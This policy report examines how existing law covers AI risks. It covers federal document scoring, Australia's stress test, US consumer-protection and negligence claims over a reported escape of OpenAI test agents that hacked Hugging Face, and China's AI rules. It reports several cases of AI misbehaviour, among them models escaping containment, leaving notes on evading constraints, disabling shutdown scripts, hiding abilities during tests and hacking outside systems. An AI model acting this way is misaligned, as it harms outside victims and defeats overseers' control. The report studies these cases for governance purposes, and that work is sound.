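### How far to trust the scoring

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read all the documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the team chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six of the documents.

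The same group had reason to be careful, because language models sometimes invented, merged or left out items when used to extract safety measures from 13 frameworks for *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025). The researchers therefore did the extraction themselves. They found the models more helpful for suggesting categories, but in that project a person reviewed every suggestion.

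The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that its classifier tends to find coverage that isn't there when a document uses the language of governance, which casts doubt on some of the high counts. In notes on one version of its online map, the group says the classifier interpreted "governance failure" too poorly for anyone to rely on that result (MIT AI Risk Initiative). Under the scoring rules for the federal count, the classifier is supposed to ignore documents that merely describe an oversight structure, but governance failure still came second, with 267 documents. The low counts are probably safer to rely on. If the classifier tends to find too much coverage, the count of 38 for goal conflict is more likely to be too high than too low.

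The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* covers a wider set of more than 1,000 documents as of March 2026. The risks these documents cover most are system security, governance failure, reliability, privacy and transparency. Multi-agent risks and AI welfare are covered least, as in the federal count. This agreement only weakly confirms the federal results, because the map uses the same archive and method, and most of its documents are American. Most documents in the map refer to AI systems or models in general, with little emphasis on frontier systems (MIT AI Risk Initiative).

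*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* uses a different selection of documents and gives a different picture. One person scored 21 laws, frameworks and company policies against 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Companies' own safety policies covered risks from frontier models best, but these policies are voluntary, and a search of federal documents would miss them. About a dozen of the 609 scores (2%) were a 3, almost all of them for EU law. One person's scores are no more reliable than a language model's, but this scale separates enforceable rules from detailed descriptions.

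### Australia's stress test

Another way to look for gaps is to describe a threat and ask specialists whether existing measures would deal with it. Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, did this in its AI Legislation Stress Test, published in August 2025. The test used the method of the United Kingdom's National Risk Assessment and involved 64 experts in fields such as AI, law, public policy and national security. *Horizon 2* (2025), a Good Ancestors submission to the Australian government, sets out the results.

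| Threat | Experts who called current measures inadequate | Experts who thought at least moderate harm likely within five years | Experts who expected high impact if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents, which do their task badly or invent results | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised agent actions, which go beyond what the user allowed | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Misuse of open-weight models after someone removes the safeguards | 86% | 52% | 67% |
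| Access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control, for example through self-replication | 93% | 18% | 74% |

In Australia, moderate harm began at about nine deaths or A$20 million in losses, and high impact at 41 deaths or A$200 million. The survey of 272 experts defined a catastrophe as over 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in losses, far above both thresholds. Fewer experts thought loss of control was likely than any other threat, but more thought Australia was unprepared for it, and 54% expected a catastrophe if it happened. The experts' top policy priority was nevertheless access to dangerous capabilities, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025).

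The test measures opinion, and a rating of "inadequate" does not identify which law fails or at what point. Good Ancestors also campaigns for an Australian AI Act. The test is not fully independent of the American research, since Alexander Saeri of MIT contributed to the test and co-wrote both the expert survey and the federal count.

The test's supporters wrote in The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) that existing Australian regulators had most AI risks under control, a concession that makes their argument more credible. The medicines regulator is best placed to deal with AI in medical devices, for example, and the aviation regulator with AI in aircraft. But the supporters found no body responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI itself. The British government had reached a similar conclusion about its own regulators in February 2024.

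Good Ancestors ran the test because Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, wanted to pause mandatory rules for high-risk AI until someone had analysed the gaps in existing law. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that the government later released a National AI Plan without the mandatory rules it had previously proposed.

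## Consumer protection and negligence law as a substitute

Australia's decision to do without mandatory AI rules is reasonable if general law already deals with the risks, and many lawyers think it mostly does. The two most relevant parts of general law are consumer protection law, which lets an authority act against businesses that deceive the public or treat it unfairly, and negligence law, which lets people claim compensation from anyone whose carelessness harmed them. Both are much older than AI, but several US authorities used consumer protection law to investigate what OpenAI had done after the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face.

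### The case for relying on existing law

Judges have adapted old rules to new machines before. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), MacPherson sued Buick after a wheel on his car collapsed and injured him. Buick argued that it owed him no duty of care because he had bought the car from a dealer. New York's highest court disagreed, and courts elsewhere gradually followed it in holding manufacturers responsible to the people who use their products. Supporters of existing law expect judges to treat AI companies the same way. General rules also already apply, and they don't depend on a definition of a dangerous model that could be out of date within a year.

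The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, took this view in July 2026. Its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers unintentional harm. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), the statement describes English law as a "well-developed flexible common law system" that has often coped with disruptive technology.

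US agencies made a similar claim in April 2023, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Justice Department's civil rights division and two other agencies declared that their existing powers covered automated systems. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". The declaration was mainly about discrimination, and the agencies' leaders have since changed, but the FTC applied the principle to OpenAI later in 2023. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms* describes the FTC's demand that OpenAI hand over its advertisements and its public statements about accuracy and risk.

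In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for regulating harmful uses of AI instead of models. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. An email provider is more likely to detect the fraud, so the main defence belongs with the provider. For biological weapons, the same approach would favour screening orders for synthetic DNA over rules on what a model may answer. Narayanan and Kapoor do not argue that current law is complete, and they want governments to collect much more evidence about how AI fails.

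Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI companies, also makes a political argument for this approach. He told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that while Congress is deadlocked, consumer protection and product liability law can do much of what AI legislation would do. Clarkson has a commercial interest in this view, but private firms can sue without waiting for a regulator.

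### Klonick on the wrong lesson from July

The law professor Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that hype about the Hugging Face intrusion was steering regulators towards the wrong fix. She wrote that OpenAI's account of models so capable that they broke out of a test was also an advertisement for the models. She thought the evidence pointed to an ordinary company that had cut corners.

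The day after OpenAI's admission, two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick objected that a kill switch is a remedy for an overpowering machine. OpenAI's handling of the 27 June alert supports her objection, since a switch makes no difference unless somebody decides to use it. But the bill would also require companies to report safety incidents, which is one of the measures Klonick wants.

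Klonick found "no clear liability" under existing law for the harm to Hugging Face, and called for mandatory incident reports, independent audits, security standards for risky tests and liability rules for harm to outsiders. Still, her argument suggests that ordinary legal concepts, such as carelessness, may describe the event quite well.

### What the state attorneys general demanded

Consumer protection law easily fits some complaints about AI. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Later that month, attorneys general from 42 states jointly subpoenaed the company (TRT World, *OpenAI subpoenaed by 42 US states over business practices and user safety*). The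 subjects included advertising, health data, minors and the chatbot's tendency to flatter users (Goddard, *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, 2026). All of these concern how OpenAI treats its own users.

The intrusion was different because nobody had bought the research prototype and the agents harmed outsiders, but the authorities still used the same kind of law.

| Authority | Legal basis | What it sought |
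|---|---|---|
| 15 state attorneys general, August 2026 | State and federal laws, including consumer protection and privacy statutes, that OpenAI "may have violated" | Preservation of records, protection for whistleblowers and a halt to tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks |
| Alabama, August 2026 | The investigation power in its Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Responses to 16 requests about the intrusion, earlier incidents and OpenAI's safety procedures |
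| California, reported in September 2026 | State consumer protection law | Information on the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models, including the July attack |
| FTC, October 2026 | The federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, then testimony from executives |

The joint letter, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent on behalf of the 15 states, could not force OpenAI to stop testing. The states would have needed a court order to do that.

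Alabama's subpoena had more legal force. *Section 8-19-9* of the Code of Alabama (2023) lets the attorney general demand documents before filing a lawsuit if they would help an inquiry into "possible violations" of the act. If a company refuses without a lawful excuse, the attorney general can ask a court to compel it.

The threshold for investigating is therefore very low, which let the state request a wide range of records. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) covers all documents about the intrusion and about every other unauthorised intrusion by an OpenAI model, as well as any notes in which agents told future versions of themselves how to escape OpenAI's constraints. Someone investigating loss of control would want much the same records.

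OpenAI invited outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research to examine the attack, but it restricted their access, limited the length of the investigation and kept the final say over publication, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026). An authority with subpoena power doesn't have to accept such terms when it investigates a company.

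Among other requests, Alabama has asked OpenAI to identify everyone who has raised a concern about the safety of any model test. Those people would be useful to investigators, but staff may be slower to raise concerns in future if they expect their names to go to a state prosecutor.

### Where no customer was deceived

The Alabama Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) that it was examining whether OpenAI's failure to make its products safe had broken consumer protection law. To win a case, the state would have to prove a violation, and the law mostly forbids forms of deception. The first practice listed in the Code of Alabama's *Section 8-19-5* (2022), for example, is passing off one company's goods as another's.

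Alabama has two ways around this. The act also has a general clause against "unconscionable" practices in trade or business, according to the legal handbook chapter *Alabama*. The state could argue that testing hacking agents with poor containment was unconscionable, although a court might find that an internal test is not a trade practice. It could also bring a conventional deception case if it found a public statement in which OpenAI described its testing as safer than it was. But that case would punish the statement, so a developer could avoid liability by promising less and testing just as carelessly.

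The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that none of the 16 requests mentions consumers in Alabama. OpenAI could use this to contest the subpoena's scope. Victims would have trouble suing under the act, since *Ala. Code § 8-19-10* mostly limits private claims to consumers who have lost money. Hugging Face, for example, is a business and did not buy anything in OpenAI's test.

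California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also subpoenaed OpenAI, as Law360 reported in *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. He has an additional basis for action in a binding agreement he obtained when he cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the agreement contains security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. A breach of those commitments might be easier to prove than consumer deception. But the agreement exists because OpenAI wanted to restructure, and it does not bind other developers.

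### The FTC and unfair practices

The FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). Each was more than 50 pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The FTC can use these orders to obtain documents, written answers and testimony under oath, though it has to go to court if a company refuses.

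Federal law is more promising than Alabama's because a practice can be unfair even if it deceives nobody. The FTC has to show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The agency has already used this test for computer security. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole guests' payment details. The FTC sued Wyndham for poor security, and in 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed that the agency could treat such failings as unfair. The case is perhaps the best evidence that old law adapts, since Congress banned unfair practices in 1938.

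The FTC could argue that OpenAI's poor containment was likely to injure people whose information was on the servers its agents attacked. Those people could do nothing to protect themselves. OpenAI would answer that the direct victim was a business, and that consumers benefit when developers find out whether their models can hack.

The test would be harder to apply to a catastrophic risk, even though such a risk is more serious. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a pandemic, a court might not accept that injury is "likely". The FTC could argue that a small chance of an enormous loss should count, but it would have to persuade a judge without a clear precedent on AI.

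The remedy is also uncertain. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against the medical laboratory LabMD because its requirement that the company make its security reasonable was too vague to enforce. An order on AI testing would need to specify the containment measures, and there is no settled standard for them. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. It has to obtain an order first, then seek penalties if the company breaks it.

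Still, a company that wants to end an investigation may agree to more than a court would impose. In earlier privacy cases, Google and Facebook accepted outside assessments every two years for 20 years. A similar settlement could give an AI developer some of the duties Klonick wants, but it would bind only that developer and would come after an incident.

### Who has sued over the intrusion

Reports conflict on whether anyone has sued, mainly because they cover different dates and plaintiffs. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company decided not to sue because it lacked the resources, according to Newsroom America. The nonprofit then filed its computer crime suit in September, and California sued in November. Neither case is a negligence claim by an organisation whose systems the agents entered.

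The Next Web reported in August that Hugging Face was exploring a sale at a valuation of $13 billion. If a company of that size thinks litigation costs too much, as Delangue explained, a volunteer project such as RubyGems is even less likely to sue. Klonick also notes that OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives selected partners access to its defensive tools. Victims that depend on a large developer for such tools may prefer to stay on good terms with it.

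### A negligence claim, step by step

If Hugging Face changed its mind, it might sue in California, where OpenAI is based. It would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss that the law compensates.

California law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others. Courts consider, among other things, whether the harm was foreseeable. The agents' task was to exploit software flaws, so damage to somebody's computers was an obvious danger if they escaped. Hugging Face would not need to show that OpenAI could have predicted which company the agents would attack.

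Foreseeability is harder to establish when an agent does something unrelated to its task, as when a Claude model sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch identifies this as a general problem, since agents produce outcomes their developers cannot fully anticipate.

American judges sometimes decide whether a defendant breached its duty of care by comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is careless if its burden is smaller. Suppose, using invented figures, that better isolation would have cost OpenAI $1 million and removed a 5% chance of a $50 million intrusion. The expected loss is $2.5 million, so under this test OpenAI should have paid for the isolation.

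Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told MIT Technology Review that there are plausible grounds for such a claim. Weil thinks Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI should have used a stronger test environment and monitored it more closely (Newsroom America). The warnings of May and June 2026 would support that argument, as would some of the press reports that the Iowa Attorney General's Office cited in its letter. Those reports describe monitoring systems that had been disconnected in earlier tests and employees who struggled to keep up with the data from several evaluations at once.

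OpenAI would reply that nobody knew about the flaw its agents used to escape, and that other developers take similar precautions. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence is harder to prove while AI safety norms are still forming.

However, following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most of the industry had none either. A court could likewise decide that the whole AI industry is behind on containment.

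Hugging Face might not have to explain what went on inside the models, either. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. A court might make a similar inference when an agent breaks into a stranger's servers, though courts have less experience of what a careful AI developer can prevent.

To prove causation, Hugging Face would have to show that the attack would probably not have happened if OpenAI had taken more care. This would be hard to show if the claim were that OpenAI should have used better isolation, because the unknown flaw might have defeated that too. A claim based on the 27 June alert avoids that problem, because if staff had stopped the evaluation and found the weakness, the 8 July attack might not have happened.

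OpenAI could argue that the agents' decisions broke the causal link between its carelessness and the harm. Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world* predicts that English courts will be unimpressed by the defence that "the AI did it", and there is little reason to think American courts would be more sympathetic. Any weaknesses in Hugging Face's own security could reduce the damages.

Proving the right kind of loss may be the hardest step in a negligence claim. Negligence law readily compensates people for injury and property damage, but much less readily for purely financial loss. In 2019 California's supreme court refused to let local businesses recover lost income after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, because the leak had not injured their owners or damaged their property. Hugging Face's losses are probably mostly staff time, replacement of credentials and harm to its reputation,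 so it would have to argue that the agents damaged its servers or data, or that it had a special relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so a contract claim might be easier, but most of the agents' other victims may have no contract with OpenAI.

A claim over misuse would have the opposite problem. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help make a pathogen, the deaths and injuries would clearly count as losses, but the victims would have to show that these would not have happened without the chatbot. The attacker might have found the same information in a textbook, and the developer would argue that the terrorist's deliberate crime was the real cause.

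### The UK statement and the EU directive

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that a special liability regime for AI harms is largely unnecessary (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). It starts from the point that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be liable, so responsibility has to rest with a company or an individual. Contracts will often settle who pays, and where there is no contract, courts will mostly apply negligence. The taskforce's statement was largely unchanged after a public consultation (Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability*, 2026).

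The statement is not binding, though English judges have relied on the taskforce's earlier work on cryptoassets. The statement is most helpful in cases with several possible defendants. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a fitness class that was full. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The user, the company that built the agent and the developer of its model might each bear some responsibility. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI filled all three roles.

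English law has its own difficulties with purely financial losses. The taskforce's conclusion is also narrower than it may sound, because a legal system can be well equipped to decide who compensates a victim but have no way to discover a dangerous test before it harms someone.

Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) contrasts the British approach with the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Under the directive, a claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove.

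These changes would help someone injured at home by a faulty AI product, but not Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. A manufacturer also has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service, which would probably protect OpenAI from claims over its research prototype.

The directive could matter a good deal if a released model helped cause mass casualties. It covers death and injury, and no longer lets countries set an overall limit on a manufacturer's liability. But a court would first have to decide whether helping a criminal makes a model defective.

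### Harms larger than a company's assets

Even a perfect negligence rule would not adequately deter the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose careless testing gives a developer a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in losses, for an expected loss of $10 billion. A $1 billion precaution that removed the risk would be a bargain for society. But if the developer has assets of $100 billion, that is the most it can lose in court, and its expected liability is only $100 million. A developer that considered only liability would not pay for the precaution.

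If a disaster has probability P and would cause losses L that exceed the company's assets A, the company faces an expected cost of P × A, while the true expected cost is P × L. The gap grows with the size of the disaster, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Developers have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including their own survival, but competition may lead them to accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

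One reply is to require developers to carry insurance. An insurer would charge careless developers more and could refuse to cover them without better containment, long before any disaster. But insurers also have limited funds, and they have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base their prices. The US nuclear industry has the best-known scheme of this kind. Reactor operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which together provide roughly $16 billion. Federal law limits the industry's liability to about that amount, well below the cost of the worst accidents. Nuclear operators also need a licence and must accept inspections, so insurance there supplements safety regulation rather than replacing it.

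Weil proposed a different solution in a 2024 article on tort law and catastrophic AI risk. He argued that courts should award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) when a smaller accident reveals that a developer was running a much larger risk. The developer would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened, while it was still able to pay.

Weil's proposal could require punitive damages far larger than US courts generally allow. Suppose that, for every 1,000 escapes by AI agents that cost $10 million each, one escape causes $10 trillion in losses. Each small escape then represents about $10 billion in catastrophic risk. To make the developer bear that cost, a court would have to award punitive damages of 1,000 times the victim's loss. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of even ten times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in 2007 it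 barred juries from using punitive damages to punish harm to people outside the case. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The proposal would therefore need a change in the law, which makes it a poor argument that existing law is enough.

Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm even if it had been careful. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) explains that American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, which are unusual and remain highly risky even with reasonable care. Testing AI agents that hack might qualify. LawAI also suggests that courts could extend employers' liability for their staff to AI agents. This would be awkward in England because the British taskforce starts from the position that an AI system is not a legal person. Calo told Axios that if American courts regard AI as socially useful, they are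 unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers.

Under strict liability, Hugging Face would not have to prove a breach of duty. But strict liability would not increase the amount a developer is able to pay, so it would do more to prevent expensive intrusions than to prevent a pandemic.

Courts can also act before a disaster by ordering a company to stop something dangerous. An injunction avoids the problem of limited assets because it forbids the activity instead of awarding damages for the harm. But the plaintiff needs evidence of the danger, and the company holds most of it. California has the results of its own inquiry and more than 80 admitted losses of control. A state that suspected a similar danger at a developer with no public incidents would have much less evidence.

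## China: adding loss of control to cybersecurity and data rules

In China, a company must complete a security assessment and file it with the government before offering a chatbot to the public. This lets the authorities intervene before an accident, whereas a court can award damages only after one. But the assessment rules grew out of computer security and data laws, so China's experience shows how far such laws can be extended to cover catastrophic risk.

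### From three laws to a test for chatbots

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires organisations that run networks to secure them and respond to incidents. The Data Security Law (2021) covers all kinds of data and sets stricter duties for data that matters to national security or the economy. The Personal Information Protection Law (2021) gives people rights over information about them, much as the GDPR does.

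On 10 July 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and six other authorities issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services (Library of Congress, *China*, 2023). Article 1 bases the measures on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and a law promoting science and technology (translation by Digital Policy Alert, *China*).

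The main requirement, in Article 17, is that services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023). The phrase comes from older rules for online platforms, and in practice it covers most public chatbots. Companies send the regulator their assessment, their rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. By April 2025, 346 services had filed, according to Hogue-Spears's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*.

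A technical standard lists 31 risks, in five groups, that the company has to assess. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published it in February 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "core socialist values" | 8 | Incitement to subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, sex, age or health |
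| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaks of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Damage to reputation, privacy or health |
| Unsuitability for specialised services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers in fields such as medicine |

Under the 2024 version, reviewers check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and 96% must be acceptable. They ask the model at least 1,000 test questions, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. They also ask at least 300 questions from a separate set that the model should refuse, and it must refuse 95% of them.

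These pass marks make more sense for offensive content than for weapons. A model that refuses a dangerous question 95% of the time answers it once in 20 attempts on average. If each attempt were independent, someone who asked 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The test also doesn't measure how useful that answer would be, so a model with expert knowledge of biology could pass while one that knows little fails.

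### The four questions for a public chatbot

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to launch a chatbot that could help someone make a biological weapon. The Interim Measures apply because the company is offering the service to the public in mainland China. It must file before launch, while it can still change the model or keep it off the market.

The duty itself is less suitable, because the standard's list of risks doesn't include a model's ability to help someone make a weapon, or its tendency to deceive people or resist being shut down. Questions about making a weapon might still come up in the tests under terrorism or national security, and the company would then have to make the chatbot refuse them.

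The Interim Measures do more than the GDPR about misuse after a service launches. If a company discovers that a user is breaking the law with its service, it must warn the user, restrict or cut off the service, keep records and report to the authorities. This duty applies only if the company notices, and only to what users do, so it would not cover a model that ignores its operator's instructions.

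The authorities have strong powers. They can refuse a filing, require a company to explain its training data and algorithms, order corrections, or suspend the service. They could keep the Shanghai chatbot off the market if they knew about its ability in biology, but the standard tests might not reveal it.

### Models that the public never uses

The Interim Measures do not apply to generative AI that companies, universities and research institutes develop and use themselves, or to technology aimed at users outside China, according to China Briefing's *How to Interpret China’s First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures*. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks products sold only to businesses may be exempt too. If the Shanghai company kept its model for its own researchers, it would not have to file anything under the measures, however dangerous the model was. The EU AI Act also has an exemption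 for research.

Open-weight models, which many leading Chinese developers publish, are another difficulty. A company that builds a public chatbot on downloaded weights has to file the chatbot with regulators, but it is less clear that publishing the weights counts as providing a service to the public in China, especially if most people who download them are abroad.

Other rules cover part of what happens inside a company. If a Chinese developer's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers, the victim would probably have to report a serious incident under the Cybersecurity Law. Under rules in force since November 2025, most network operators have four hours to report. The developer might also have to report if its own network was compromised, but this raises the same difficulty as NIS2 in Europe.

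China's rules on research ethics come closer to filling the gap. Trial measures in force since December 2023 require organisations that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up an ethics committee of at least seven people. Outside experts must review some projects a second time, including highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. This binding duty applies during development. However, an agent built to find software flaws fits the category only loosely, and the company's own committee does the first review.

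### How catastrophic risk entered the rules

The 2024 technical standard already had a short passage on catastrophic risk, separate from its list of 31 risks. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for the use of AI to make malware or biological and chemical weapons. It included no test or pass mark for this advice. Later texts are much more detailed, but nearly all of the added material is guidance.

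| Text | What it added | Legal effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024 | A scenario in which AI competes with humans for control; a warning about help with weapons | Guidance |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Preventing loss of control as a governing principle | Guidance |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | State support for AI and stronger monitoring of its risks | Binding law, but its AI article sets no specific duty for developers |
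| Opinions on AI agents, May 2026 | Limits on agents' decisions; filing, testing and recalls in sensitive sectors | Government policy that regulators still have to put into practice |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Examples of models resisting shutdown, deceiving testers and escaping tests | Guidance |

TC260 wrote the frameworks under the CAC's direction. The 2024 version said it could not be ruled out that future AI would obtain resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the new principle to threats to human survival.

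The frameworks also cover misuse. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that TC260 recognises both weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as routes to an AI catastrophe. The 2024 framework warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This warning is more explicit than anything in the UNESCO or OECD principles.

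The frameworks have not replaced China's older priorities. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that version 2.0 shows growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models, while the Communist Party keeps its "unwavering focus" on the content of information.

The amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. They raised fines for breaches of cybersecurity duties and extended the law's reach abroad, as the Library of Congress' *China* (2026) explains. Under the new Article 20, translated in Chambers' *Key Points of China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments*, China "strengthens risk monitoring, assessment, and security supervision" for AI. This gives regulators a statutory basis for new AI safety rules. Until they write those rules, a developer does not violate Article 20 by failing to test for dangerous capabilities.

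### The 2026 texts on agents

In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies published a policy on AI agents. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* lists "loss of operational control" among the security risks, along with data poisoning, privacy leaks and system vulnerabilities. Under the policy, users should keep the final say over what agents do, and agents should not go beyond what users have authorised.

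For sensitive sectors and key industries, the agencies want regulators to decide where companies may use agents, and to require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, they prefer self-assessment and industry rules. This division by sector has the weakness that the British government identified in its own approach. If the level of control depends on an agent's intended use, an agent built for ordinary programming would get the lighter treatment, even though it could break out of a developer's test and attack a hospital or a power company.

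According to Geopolitechs, catastrophic risk is not central to the document, and many Chinese experts think the more dramatic scenarios assume agents with unlimited resources and permissions. These experts argue that people can impose quotas, spending limits and shutdown mechanisms. Such controls are worth having, but they must work even if the agent tries to get around them, and OpenAI's controls failed to do so in July. In August, according to The Straits Times, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 model bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

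TC260 takes such behaviour more seriously in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026). The framework's examples include models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities after recognising a test, or broke into real systems to improve their test scores. The last example matches the intrusion into Hugging Face two months earlier. TC260 is also concerned that AI which improves itself could develop faster than people can predict or control, and wants AI to remain under human control at all times.

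Version 3.0 has a chapter of advice for model developers, so it covers the research stage that the Interim Measures leave out. But the framework "is not mandatory", according to the legal scholar Wen Yuheng in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Wen described it as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI companies. Companies could therefore have a reason to follow the advice, since those that need approval for their next chatbot benefit from staying on good terms with the regulator.

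### Do Chinese developers test for these risks?

Researchers rather than regulators produced the most detailed early Chinese work. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. It has two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning that developers should strengthen safeguards, and a red line marks a risk they should not accept.

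The laboratory also tested leading Chinese and foreign models in seven areas. No model crossed a red line, but some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or for deception and scheming. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line. These results show that Chinese researchers can test for much more than the filing standard requires. They are weak evidence of how dangerous current models are, because capabilities have advanced a great deal since mid-2025.

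Developers have disclosed less. In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies signed voluntary commitments that included testing their models for safety but set no danger thresholds. A large state-affiliated think tank later found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term.

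On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers of open-weight models, published a summary of its policy on severe risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), DeepSeek assesses what a model can do, how it tends to behave and whether safeguards work.

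DeepSeek tests models that it plans to publish without the filters that protect its online service, because people who download the weights do not get those filters. It then compares the model with its competitors in each risk area, as 刘 (Liu, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes:

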